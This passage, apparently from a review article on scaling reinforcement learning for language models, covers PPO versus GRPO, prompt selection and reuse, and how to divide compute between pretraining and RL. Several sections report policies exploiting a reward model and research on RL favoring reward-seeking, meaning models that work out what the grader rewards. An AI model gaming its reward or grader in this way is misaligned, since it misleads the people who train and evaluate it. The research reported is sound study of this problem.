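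The team varied how much PPO relied on the critic. PPO can judge a token by the final reward, by the critic's predictions later in the same answer, or by a mixture of the two. Using the later predictions reduces noise but passes the critic's errors on to the policy. At the start of a long answer, the final reward's weight ranged from less than 0.01 percent in the setting that relied most on the critic to about 51 percent in the setting that relied on it least.

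PPO generally did better with small batches, and GRPO caught up as the batches grew. For a 3B policy trained on math problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 rollouts, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 or more. For a 4B policy trained on command-line tasks that took up to 64 turns, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and all the methods scored within 0.6 points of one another at 2,048.

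On the command-line tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 percent less compute. PPO's critic therefore saves compute when a developer can run only small batches, but uses more compute than it saves when batches are large.

#### Noise and bias in the gradient

To explain this, Wei and colleagues measured how closely an update's direction follows the true gradient. Their measure is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For an update with b rollouts, its expected value is approximately

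c / √(1 + ν/b)

Here c is the cosine the method would reach with unlimited rollouts, and ν measures the noise. A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but can't raise the cosine above c. A critic typically lowers ν, which helps when batches are small, but its errors also lower c and so limit the cosine that large batches can reach.

Suppose PPO has c = 0.80 and ν = 200, and GRPO has c = 0.95 and ν = 1,000.

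| Rollouts per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 2,048 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 16,384 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

With these numbers, GRPO overtakes PPO at about 1,750 rollouts. If PPO relied less on the critic, its c would be higher and GRPO would need a larger batch to match it. In the experiments, GRPO overtook the PPO setting that relied most on the critic in six of seven comparisons. Against the two settings that relied less on the critic, GRPO more often only matched PPO or did worse.

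The critic also helped more in longer tasks, because credit for one final reward has to be divided among more actions. In a simulated pendulum task, GRPO needed 4 rollouts to overtake PPO's heaviest setting when episodes lasted 5 actions, 256 rollouts at 25 actions, and 65,536 at 200. In a simulated running task, GRPO's noise rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes lengthened from 5 to 200 actions.

The formula closely matched direct measurements in these simulations, where the team could estimate the true gradient from about two million rollouts. The team did not measure gradients in the language models, so the only evidence there is that test scores followed the same pattern. The command-line results come from one training run per setting.

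The number of prompts may also explain part of PPO's early lead. With 128 rollouts per update, PPO could train on 128 different command-line tasks, while GRPO, which used 16 samples per task, covered 8. By the variance formula, that alone makes PPO's updates less noisy. The experiment doesn't separate this benefit from that of having a critic that evaluates individual steps.

Unusually, the team also trained the critics before RL began and gave them information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution to a math problem or the tests that would grade a command-line task. In preference RLHF, there is usually no reference solution to give the critic, so the critic may replace fewer samples.

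## The number, variety and difficulty of training prompts

The size, variety and difficulty of a prompt collection are separate choices from the number of prompts per batch. For example, a run can draw batches of 32 prompts from a collection of 500 or 5 million. The effects of size, variety and difficulty are hard to study separately because collecting more prompts usually also changes their variety and difficulty.

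### Five million extra prompts

Hou and colleagues' policy, trained with a learned reward, had mostly stopped improving on reasoning tests well before it finished 200,000 prompts. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Shen and colleagues at ByteDance, reports a similar result at a larger scale. The team had one million prompts covering math, code, instruction following, creative writing and other tasks. They collected about five million more (six million, according to a caption), mainly from open sources, and used PPO to train a policy of about 25B parameters on the combined set. The policy scored 37.7 on the team's tests, the same as a policy trained on the original million. Its scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

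The reward for code came from programs that ran tests. For most other tasks, it came from a generative reward model, which compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and gave a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant that the two were equally good. The reference for math and other reasoning tasks was a known correct solution. For open-ended tasks, an ordinary preference reward model chose the best of several answers from the supervised model as the reference.

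About 90 percent of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which would mean that the policy had beaten references picked for their quality. The researchers read the answers and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references and had scored well by exploiting the reward model. This exploitation was more common and more severe at higher scores.

Their selection method, Pre-PPO, therefore normalizes the scores from the first run within each kind of task and keeps the lowest-scoring 10 percent of the new prompts. The team added these to the original million and trained again, this time starting with code and math. The table compares this combined method with PPO on the original prompts. The large policy has about 150B parameters, and the second test set is harder than the first.

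| Policy | Test | Original prompts | Selected prompts, code and math first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25B | First test set | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| 25B | Second test set | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| 150B | First test set | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| 150B | Second test set | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| 150B | Human ratings | 64.4 | 67.6 |

The researchers used the first test set to pick each run's best checkpoint, so the second is the fairer comparison, although the two sets share some prompts. For the 150B policy, selecting prompts accounted for 1.1 of the 1.4 points gained on the second set. The researchers selected those prompts with the 25B policy, so a developer may not need to repeat the selection at full size.

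Keeping the lowest-scoring 20 or 50 percent of the new prompts gave noticeably worse results than keeping 10 percent. Shen and colleagues conclude that good prompts are scarce. Raising the cutoff adds only prompts that scored higher than those already selected, and high scores were a sign of exploitation. The result therefore doesn't show that using five times as many equally good prompts would hurt.

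Another experiment suggests that the type of task matters. Putting the rejected math and logic prompts back slightly improved overall performance. The harm probably came from the rejected creative-writing and role-play prompts, where the reward model had no correct solution to compare responses with.

### Why code and math came first

The ByteDance team began training with code alone, gradually added math, and ended with the full mixture, partly because some rewards stayed useful for longer than others. On tasks scored by programs, test scores rose throughout training. On tasks scored by a reward model, they rose until about step 2,800 if the model was given correct solutions. If it wasn't, they rose until about step 2,100 and then fell. Starting with code and math gives the policy time to learn from the more reliable rewards before the open-ended ones stop being useful.

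The team also suspected that the order affects which differences between answers the policy learns to distinguish. They sampled five answers to each prompt and measured how much editing was needed to turn one into another. Programs and reward models with correct solutions often gave very different scores to nearly identical answers, which is appropriate because one wrong digit can make a solution incorrect. Reward models without correct solutions mainly separated answers that looked very different. A policy that learns these coarse differences first may lose variety in its answers before it learns the finer ones.

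That explanation is a hypothesis, since the team never trained on prompts sorted by the size of these differences. For the 150B policy, the order of training added only 0.3 points overall to the gain from prompt selection, though it added 1.2 points on coding and 1.1 on science and math.

### Repeating problems that have checkable answers

False high scores are less of a concern when a program checks the answers. But problems with reliable answers take effort to collect, so many developers train on the same ones repeatedly.

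Under Tan and colleagues' power law, training on ten times as many math problems removes about the same share of errors as using ten times as much compute. But the runs with more problems also had more updates, so the law can't separate the effect of the new problems from that of the extra updates.

In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues fixed the total number of problems a run processed, counting repeats, and varied how many were different. For example, a run that processes 50,000 problems could use 50,000 different ones once, 2,000 of them 25 times, or 500 of them 100 times. The smaller sets kept the same mix of difficulty, and every pass went from easy problems to hard ones. The final error rate did not increase significantly with up to 25 repeats. With 100 repeats, the policy clearly overfitted, meaning it did worse on new problems.

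RL may tolerate repeated prompts well because the policy generates new answers on each pass. These answers provide new feedback as long as the policy doesn't yet succeed or fail every time on that prompt.

Cheng and colleagues compared sets of 500 and 6,000 math problems with checked answers. The best number of samples per prompt was 512 for the larger set and 256 for the smaller one, where 512 led to overfitting and falling validation scores. For small sets, they recommend more prompts per batch, fewer samples per prompt and fewer updates.

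The two studies are compatible because a run repeats a small set of prompts sooner. At 32 prompts per batch, 25 passes take about 390 updates with 500 problems and about 4,700 with 6,000 problems. A developer with a small set can therefore train for a while without hurting performance, but has to watch the validation score. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the largest safe number of passes was somewhere between 25 and 100, and it could differ for other models and tasks.

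### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on a single math problem with a checked answer. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, and its average over six math benchmarks rose from 17.6 to 35.7 percent. Training on about 1,200 problems, including that one, gave almost the same results, 73.6 and 35.9 percent. Test scores kept improving after the policy could solve the training problem nearly every time.

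Much of this gain came from better answer formatting. The untrained model often failed to present its answer in the format the grader expected, and RL on almost any problem corrects that. Wang and colleagues estimate that 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained on MATH-500 were beyond this correction, as were 7.0 of the 18.1 points gained on the six-benchmark average.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for part of the rest. On the 7B version of the same model, training on one problem raised the MATH-500 score by 26.0 points, a full set with correct answers raised it by 29.1, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can't have taught the model any. Instead, RL seems to have made the model use habits from pretraining more often, such as writing code to work through a problem. Such rewards often failed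 to help Llama and OLMo models, which lack the same habits.

The single-problem result therefore shows how little data it can take to bring out what a model already does well. It is much weaker evidence of how many problems a long run needs once those easy gains are gone. Tan and colleagues' reuse experiment also used Qwen2.5 models, so other model families may tolerate less repetition.

### Prompts that give no signal

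If all the answers to a prompt receive the same reward, the reward variance is zero and the prompt gives GRPO no learning signal. The prompt still uses up rollouts and can weaken the update.

Suppose a batch has 48 prompts with 16 answers each, and 12 of the prompts have zero variance. If the trainer averages the loss over all 48, the 12 zeros make the update a quarter smaller. The trainer can instead drop those prompts and average over the other 36. This restores the size of the update and needs no extra rollouts, but the smaller batch is noisier. Alternatively, the trainer can draw more prompts until the batch again has 48 with mixed results, which the DAPO recipe calls dynamic sampling. If a quarter of the new prompts also have zero variance, this takes 64 prompts, or 1,024 rollouts instead of 768.

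If a share z of prompts has zero reward variance, resampling multiplies the number of rollouts by 1/(1 − z). This factor is 1.33 when z is 25 percent and 5 when z is 80 percent. Resampling therefore requires the most extra rollouts on very hard problem sets and late in training, when the policy has mastered many of its problems.

Khatri and colleagues compared dropping zero-variance prompts with keeping them, using checked math problems. Dropping them led to a higher asymptote, so the team included this step in ScaleRL. They did not compare dropping these prompts with resampling.

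They also found a higher asymptote when they permanently removed any problem that the policy had solved at least 90 percent of the time. They reasoned that a problem that has become easy usually stays easy. Kim and colleagues' later figures only partly support this, since about a fifth of fully solved problems were no longer fully solved one pass later.

A threshold of 90 percent also removes some problems the policy could still learn from. With 16 samples per problem, a policy with a true pass rate of 90 percent makes at least one mistake in 81 percent of groups. If one group of 16 were enough to trigger removal, even a problem with a true pass rate of 80 percent would have a 14 percent chance of removal on each pass through the data. These losses may be acceptable in a set of 53,000 problems but could matter in a set of 500.

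Both gains in the asymptote come from an early version of the recipe. In the finished ScaleRL recipe, individual components mainly affected efficiency. Filtering by difficulty therefore reliably saves compute, but there is less evidence that it raises the asymptote of a recipe that already works well.

Zero-variance prompts can also affect training through parts of the loss that don't depend on the reward. Some recipes add a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, which encourages varied answers. Cheng and colleagues used both on easy problems, to keep the answers from becoming too uniform, but neither on hard ones, where an entropy bonus alone could make the answers increasingly random and long. Leaving zero-variance prompts out of these terms reduced the instability, but removing the terms gave higher scores.

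Khatri et al. and Shen et al. both discard prompts on which the policy scores well, but for different reasons. When a program checks the answers, a high score means that the policy has little left to learn from the prompt, whereas a high score from a reward model may mean that the policy has found an error in the reward. Low scores from a reward model are also ambiguous, because a good answer can get a low score by mistake.

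### Mixing hard and easy problems

Easy problems may teach a model little, so Cheng and colleagues tested training only on hard ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of 5,000 math problems with checked answers. They sorted the problems by how often the starting model solved them in 128 tries.

| Training set | Never solved | Solved 30–60% of the time | Solved 60–90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
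| Hard only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two levels | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Three levels | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Training only on the hardest problems made the policy much worse at problems it could previously solve, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Replacing half of the hardest problems with easier ones prevented most of this loss and only slightly lowered performance on the hardest problems.

Adding the easiest group did not help, and it sometimes lowered scores on both the hardest and the middle group, perhaps because the policy solved the easiest problems so often that they gave little signal. But the three-level set also had only half as many middle-group problems as the two-level set, which alone could explain the lower scores. A test that kept the number of middle-group problems constant would settle this.

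In each of the three sets, 64 samples per prompt eventually did better than 8, except in tests on the easiest problems. The mixture changed how much compute it took before 64 did better, so a developer who changes the mixture may also have to change the number of samples per prompt.

These results also suggest a risk in permanently removing solved problems. A solved problem may give a training signal again if the policy starts to forget how to solve it, but once the problem is removed, training can't detect or correct the forgetting. Khatri and colleagues' threshold worked well on their math set, but the forgetting experiment is a reason to keep some easier problems in the validation set.

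### From single answers to environments

Training on more problems of one kind mostly improves a policy on that kind. The policies that Tan and colleagues trained on math barely improved at code and science. The obvious remedy is to train on several kinds of task at once. When Khatri and colleagues trained one policy on math and code together, its scores on both continued to follow their fitted curves beyond the range used to fit them. They did not vary the proportions of math and code, so the experiment doesn't show which mixture works best.

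By 2026, many researchers were also training on interactive tasks. Each task runs in an environment, a program that lets the policy act over several turns, for instance by running commands, searching or clicking, and then checks whether the policy reached the goal. One environment can supply many different tasks, but building it takes more work than writing a math problem.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of adding simpler environments. Each of its 400 environments generates problems of one type, checks the answers, and makes the problems harder as the policy improves. The policy gives a single answer to each problem, so the environments are not fully interactive. Training on all 400 raised a 1.5B reasoning model's average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 points. The model had already been through long RL training, and continuing that original training added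 only 0.49 points while using more than three times as much compute.

The comparison combines the effects of the new environments' variety and their adjustable difficulty. Adjusting the difficulty keeps problems from becoming too easy, which also avoids many zero-variance prompts. The team found that performance on new kinds of problems improved as they added environments, which is better evidence that variety itself helps.

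There is less evidence from fully interactive tasks. Adding tasks helped in *CUA-Gym*. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, repeating tasks stopped helping after one pass, whereas Tan and colleagues' math policies tolerated 25. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute this difference to the type of task alone, but a repetition limit measured on math is a poor guide to the limit for agents.

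### Which strategies varied training favors

Variety may also affect how a policy earns its reward. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues developed a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a pattern in a model's behavior or reasoning more common during RL. They predict that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and provides it.

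Training on more environments favors general strategies over tricks that work in only one. Suppose a run makes 10,000 updates. With 10 environments, each gets 1,000 updates, which is enough to reinforce a trick that works only there. With 1,000 environments, each gets 10. A strategy that works everywhere can gain from all 10,000 updates in both cases, so its advantage over the local tricks grows with the number of environments. This applies to reward-seeking, but also to harmless strategies such as reading the instructions carefully or testing one's code.

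A trait can spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a toy policy with GRPO on a reward that depended only on the quality of its actions, and varied how an unrewarded trait was associated with quality. The trait became more common when the association was positive and less common when it was negative. If none of the available actions had the trait, it could not spread. By this account, RL can spread reward-seeking only if the model already reasons about its reward sometimes and scores higher when it does.

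However, reward-seeking reasoning may become common even if it is very rare at first. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, which also proposes that diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, such reasoning can dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. The diversity needed is roughly a straight-line function of the initial probability of reward-seeking when both are on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the diversity needed by a roughly constant factor.

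Evidence from real language models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that later checkpoints of an o3 run sided more with the grader. In the forum post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this and did not find the effect. The post used Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with checked answers. Neither result tests the prediction about variety, because both compare stages in the training of one model. A direct test would train copies of the same model with equal compute, some on few environments and others on many, and then measure how much each copy follows the grader.

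## Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

Most studies of RL scaling start from a finished pretrained model and measure how much it improves with more RL. A developer who trains a model from scratch also has to decide how to divide compute between pretraining and RL. More pretraining gives the policy a better starting point but leaves less compute for RL.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026) is the most direct study of this tradeoff. It uses chess because varying both pretraining and RL across many ordinary language models would take too much compute. A program checks every move, so the results are about RL with verifiable rewards.

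### Pretraining and RL on chess

The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on games people played on the chess website Lichess. The training data contained only sequences of moves. Each move takes four tokens, which give the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special feature such as check. The vocabulary has 81 tokens. Pretraining runs covered about 200 million to 52 billion tokens and used 6.5 × 10^16 to 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

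The team then taught the models to reason before moving by training them to imitate worked solutions to 33,000 puzzles. Each solution lists several ways the game could continue and then gives the correct moves, all in chess notation. Finally, the team trained the models with GRPO on 62,300 puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if it played the whole solution correctly and 0 otherwise.

The RL runs used models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters and started from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining, for 36 combinations in all. With small total budgets, the policies with the highest pass rates had used nearly all their compute for pretraining, because extra RL couldn't make up for a weak starting checkpoint. RL's share of compute in the best runs grew with the budget, rising from 5 to 32 percent for the 20M model.

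The best split also depended on the metric. RL kept raising the pass rate, but for all except the smallest model it barely changed pass@16, and sometimes lowered it. A developer who can try many answers and keep a correct one would therefore often do better by using more of the compute for pretraining.

Changes in the policies' move probabilities help explain this. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the policy already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move that had a probability below 5 percent into the policy's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves that the policy already favored.

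### A joint law for both stages

The team used the log-linear formula for RL compute and predicted its two coefficients from pretraining:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

R is the pass rate on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, L is the pretraining loss on held-out games, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL is the RL compute. C_ref is fixed at 10^20 FLOP, so f(L) is the predicted pass rate after 10^20 FLOP of RL. Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds g percentage points, where g is the slope. For example, if f(L) is 40 percent and g is 6 points, the law predicts 34 percent after 10^19 FLOP of RL and 28 percent after 10^18.

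Models with lower pretraining loss tended to score higher after RL. The rank correlation between loss and score strengthened as RL continued, from a magnitude of 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10^20. Pretraining loss predicted scores after extensive RL better than it predicted scores before RL.

The slope rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. Larger models also had slightly steeper slopes at the same number of tokens. More pretraining therefore raises the score that a policy reaches with a given amount of RL, and it makes each further increase in RL compute improve the score more.

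### Computing the best split

To find the best split, the researchers combined the joint law with a formula like the one Hoffmann and colleagues introduced, which predicts pretraining loss from model size and tokens. They considered 13 model sizes from 20 million to 2 billion parameters and 260 budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP. For each pairing of size and budget, they tried 400 ways of dividing the compute.

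If a 50M-parameter model has a total budget of 4 × 10^17 FLOP and RL gets 20 percent, pretraining gets 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP, enough for about 1.1 billion tokens at 6N FLOP per token. One formula predicts the loss from the model size and token count, and the joint law predicts the pass rate from that loss and the RL compute. Repeating this calculation for other splits shows which one has the highest predicted pass rate.

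A little calculus gives the same answer without a search. At the best split for a given model size, moving a small amount of compute from one stage to the other no longer changes the result, which requires

C_RL / C_pt = G_RL / G_pt

Compute should be divided between pretraining and RL in proportion to the points each gains per tenfold increase in its own compute, measured near the current split. If ten times the pretraining compute would add 20 points and ten times the RL compute would add 5, pretraining should get four times as much compute as RL, or 80 percent of the total.

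The study calculated that the best share of compute for RL rose from about 20 percent at the budget where a 50M model first became the best choice to about 28 percent at the budget where a 680M model did. By the rule above, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute helped about 4 times as much as a tenfold increase in RL compute at the smaller budget, and about 2.6 times as much at the larger one.

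For any amount of compute left after RL, the best balance between model size and pretraining tokens stayed close to what it would be without RL. A developer following this result would first set aside compute for RL and then plan pretraining as usual.

The study measures compute in FLOP, but RL usually performs fewer FLOP per GPU-hour than pretraining. Since the law depends on the logarithm of compute, the same rule applies to a budget in GPU-hours. If tenfold increases help about as much as before, 28 percent of the GPU-hours should go to RL, which would be less than 28 percent of the FLOP.

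### How far the chess law carries

The best share of compute for RL rose by about 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Extrapolating to a trillion parameters would give RL about half of all compute, but the study offers little support for this forecast. Training a dense trillion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, almost a million times the largest pretraining budget in the chess experiments.

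The log-linear formula also doesn't account for RL leveling off, which shrinks G_RL and lowers the best share of compute for RL. The researchers could fit a sigmoid only for the 20M model. The sigmoid's asymptote was higher when pretraining loss was lower, so pretraining seems to affect where RL levels off as well as its early gains.

The team tested the law by leaving out one run at a time and predicting its result from the others. The predictions were good when the team supplied the measured pretraining loss. This shows that the law can interpolate between the runs, which is easier than predicting the results of much larger ones.

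The best split could also be different for language, because chess has an exact reward, a tiny vocabulary and puzzles that require no knowledge of the world. A model that has to know medicine or law may need more pretraining before RL becomes worthwhile.

A smaller experiment on math gives some evidence that the pattern extends beyond chess. The team pretrained a 1B language model on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and saved 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. After RL on about 25,000 math problems, checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher, and the slope again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the token count. But the experiment used only one model size, and all checkpoints came from a single run. Because loss fell as tokens increased in that run, the experiment can't separate their effects. The team also did not calculate the best compute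 split for math.

None of this applies directly to preference RLHF, where overoptimizing the learned reward can make G_RL negative, whatever the total budget. For its 175B InstructGPT model, OpenAI used less than 2 percent as much compute for RL as for pretraining, which may have been reasonable with a learned reward.

### One bit per answer

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) gives a reason to expect poor returns from RL. A model can learn something from every token it predicts during pretraining, but in RL with a right-or-wrong reward, it may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether its answer was correct.

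Ord measures this difference in bits. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a pretraining token can convey. Once a model has learned how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11. When pretraining is well underway, the model can predict most tokens fairly well from context, and Ord estimates that each conveys about 3 bits.

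A right-or-wrong reward conveys at most 1 bit per answer. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, the comparison is as follows:

- Pretraining on 10,000 tokens offers about 10,000 × 3 = 30,000 bits.
- RL on one 10,000-token answer offers at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token.

The gap in information between pretraining and RL is slightly wider per FLOP than per token. Pretraining takes about 6N FLOP per token and GRPO without a reference model takes about 8N, which raises the ratio from 30,000 to 40,000. Sampling more answers per prompt doesn't narrow the gap, because 16 answers provide at most 16 bits but take 16 times as many tokens. For an agent that writes a million tokens before it succeeds or fails, the ratio per token is 3 million.

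RL gets at most 1 bit of information per answer, and only when the policy succeeds half of the time. The average falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10 or 90 percent, because the result is more predictable, and to 0.08 bits at 1 or 99 percent.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord acknowledges that a model may fail to absorb all the information available, and that rewards with partial credit can convey more than 1 bit. Bits also vary in value. Whether an answer was correct nearly always matters for the task, while much of pretraining goes into predicting details such as the exact wording of a careless online comment.

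A small amount of useful information can improve a model substantially, as the longest RL run of Khatri and colleagues shows. It made 7,400 updates with 2,048 answers each, or about 15 million answers, so its rewards conveyed at most 15 million bits. At 3 bits per token, pretraining would offer as much information in 5 million tokens, the length of a few dozen books. The RL run raised the policy's pass rate on new math problems until it leveled off near 65 percent. Pretraining on a few dozen more books would be very unlikely to do the same for a model already trained on trillions of tokens.

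RL also trains the policy on its own mistakes. Suppose a policy solves a certain kind of equation but drops a minus sign in four answers out of ten. Predicting the next word in a textbook does little to correct this, since the textbook doesn't contain the mistake. RL samples answers with and without the mistake, and lowers the probability of the wrong ones. But the correction is imprecise because the reward doesn't identify the faulty step. The chess policies sometimes became more confident in wrong moves.

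Ord attributes RL's success to its teaching narrow skills in depth, while pretraining teaches a little about almost everything. He therefore expects RL to produce fewer unplanned abilities than pretraining did. Some evidence on transfer fits this view. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, training on math barely improved performance on code or science, and other policies trained on math got worse at following precise instructions.

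Counting bits can't determine the best split because it doesn't measure G_RL or G_pt. But it does give a reason not to apply the chess percentages to long tasks. The chess models were pretrained on sequences of only 1,024 tokens, so their answers were probably much shorter than 10,000 tokens and provided more reward information per FLOP.

### What pretraining loss leaves out

In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how much one can learn about a model from its pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki argues that most other methods draw on intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large amount of data. He proposes that companies compare models by pretraining loss and use it to help set shared safety limits.

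This loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). OpenAI's figures start at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 (listed by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. That loss is equivalent to 1.1 bits per token, well below Ord's 3. On text this predictable, 10,000 tokens would provide about 11,000 bits, which narrows the gap with RL but leaves it very large.

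METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that the loss in these data fell 7.1 times as fast after February 2026 as before (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The analysis covered 13 OpenAI models tested on a fixed set of the company's own code. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier pace and one year at the later pace.

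Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from later training stages and the move to reasoning models, because loss barely changed over that period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributes it to reasoning models. A late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) dates OpenAI's speedup to 2024, when its pretraining loss was nearly flat, and Anthropic's to late 2025. The comment raises the possibility that Anthropic's speedup came later because it began large-scale RL for reasoning later.

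Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it doesn't depend on the RL stage. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives his comparison of loss with Anthropic's own index of general capability:

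| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5, which Ord says used about ten times as much pretraining as its predecessors, scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

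Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to RL. Some of the lead also comes from the long reasoning o3 writes before it answers. The comparison doesn't include RL compute, so it can't show whether pretraining or RL gave more points per FLOP.

The chess law is compatible with much of what both scientists say. Lower pretraining loss predicts a higher score among models that have had the same amount of RL, as Pachocki's view implies, but loss alone can misrank models that have had different amounts, as it does with GPT-4.5 and o3. The two scientists disagree mainly about whether to treat RL as a way of using what pretraining produced or as a separate source of progress that needs its own measure.

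The faster fall in OpenAI's loss is not evidence that developers should move compute from RL to pretraining. The data show loss by date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from more compute rather than better methods or data. The test set is also small, and a switch to a new set of tokens after GPT-4 may have distorted the earlier trend. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some of the improvement.

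METR has also examined why loss broke its trend in 2026 when two indices of general capability did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR presents this as a research note that has had less review than its usual reports.

The measure that companies choose to limit could change how they divide compute. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining loss alone would push developers toward RL, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (*Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026), the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

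## Trading RL training compute against inference compute

A developer can also improve answers after training by letting the model reason longer or by sampling several answers and choosing among them. Both use more inference compute per query. The exchange rate is the factor by which RL compute would have to grow to match the gain from a given increase in inference compute.

Suppose scores rise by s_RL points for every tenfold increase in RL compute and by s_inf points for every tenfold increase in inference compute. The two gains are equal when

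s_RL · log₁₀ F_RL = s_inf · log₁₀ F_inf

where F_RL and F_inf are the factors by which each kind of compute grows. Solving for the RL factor gives

F_RL = F_inf^(s_inf / s_RL)

If the slopes are equal, using 100 times the inference compute gives the same gain as using 100 times the RL training compute. If the inference slope is twice as steep, it gives the same gain as using 100², or 10,000, times the RL training compute. The formula holds only where both curves are roughly straight against log compute.

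Nearly all the evidence comes from games and problems with checkable answers. The closest result for a learned reward is from Hou and colleagues, who found that best-of-n raised scores more than PPO did.

### A rate measured on a board game

Before reasoning models existed, Jones (2021) measured an exchange rate between training and inference compute in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Jones trained about 200 small networks to play Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The training method, AlphaZero, starts from random play, learns from games against itself, and searches a tree of possible continuations before each move. The networks trained with searches of 64 nodes, and Jones then tested them with searches of 1 to 512 nodes.

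On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search compute needed for the same level of play by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single node. By the formula above, 100 times as much search compute had the same effect as only about 50 times as much training compute.

Jones had thought inference compute was much cheaper than training compute and hadn't expected one to replace the other so easily. It probably can because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

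The rate may not apply to language models. The Hex networks had no pretraining, and some used more training compute because they were larger, not because they trained for longer. AlphaZero also learns differently from PPO and GRPO.

### Reading the o1 and o3 charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1, plots accuracy on the AIME against RL compute in one chart and inference compute in another, both on logarithmic axes without numbers. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), estimated the exchange rate between the two kinds of compute from these charts. A later version of the charts, with relative numbers on the axes, confirmed that each covers about a hundredfold increase in compute.

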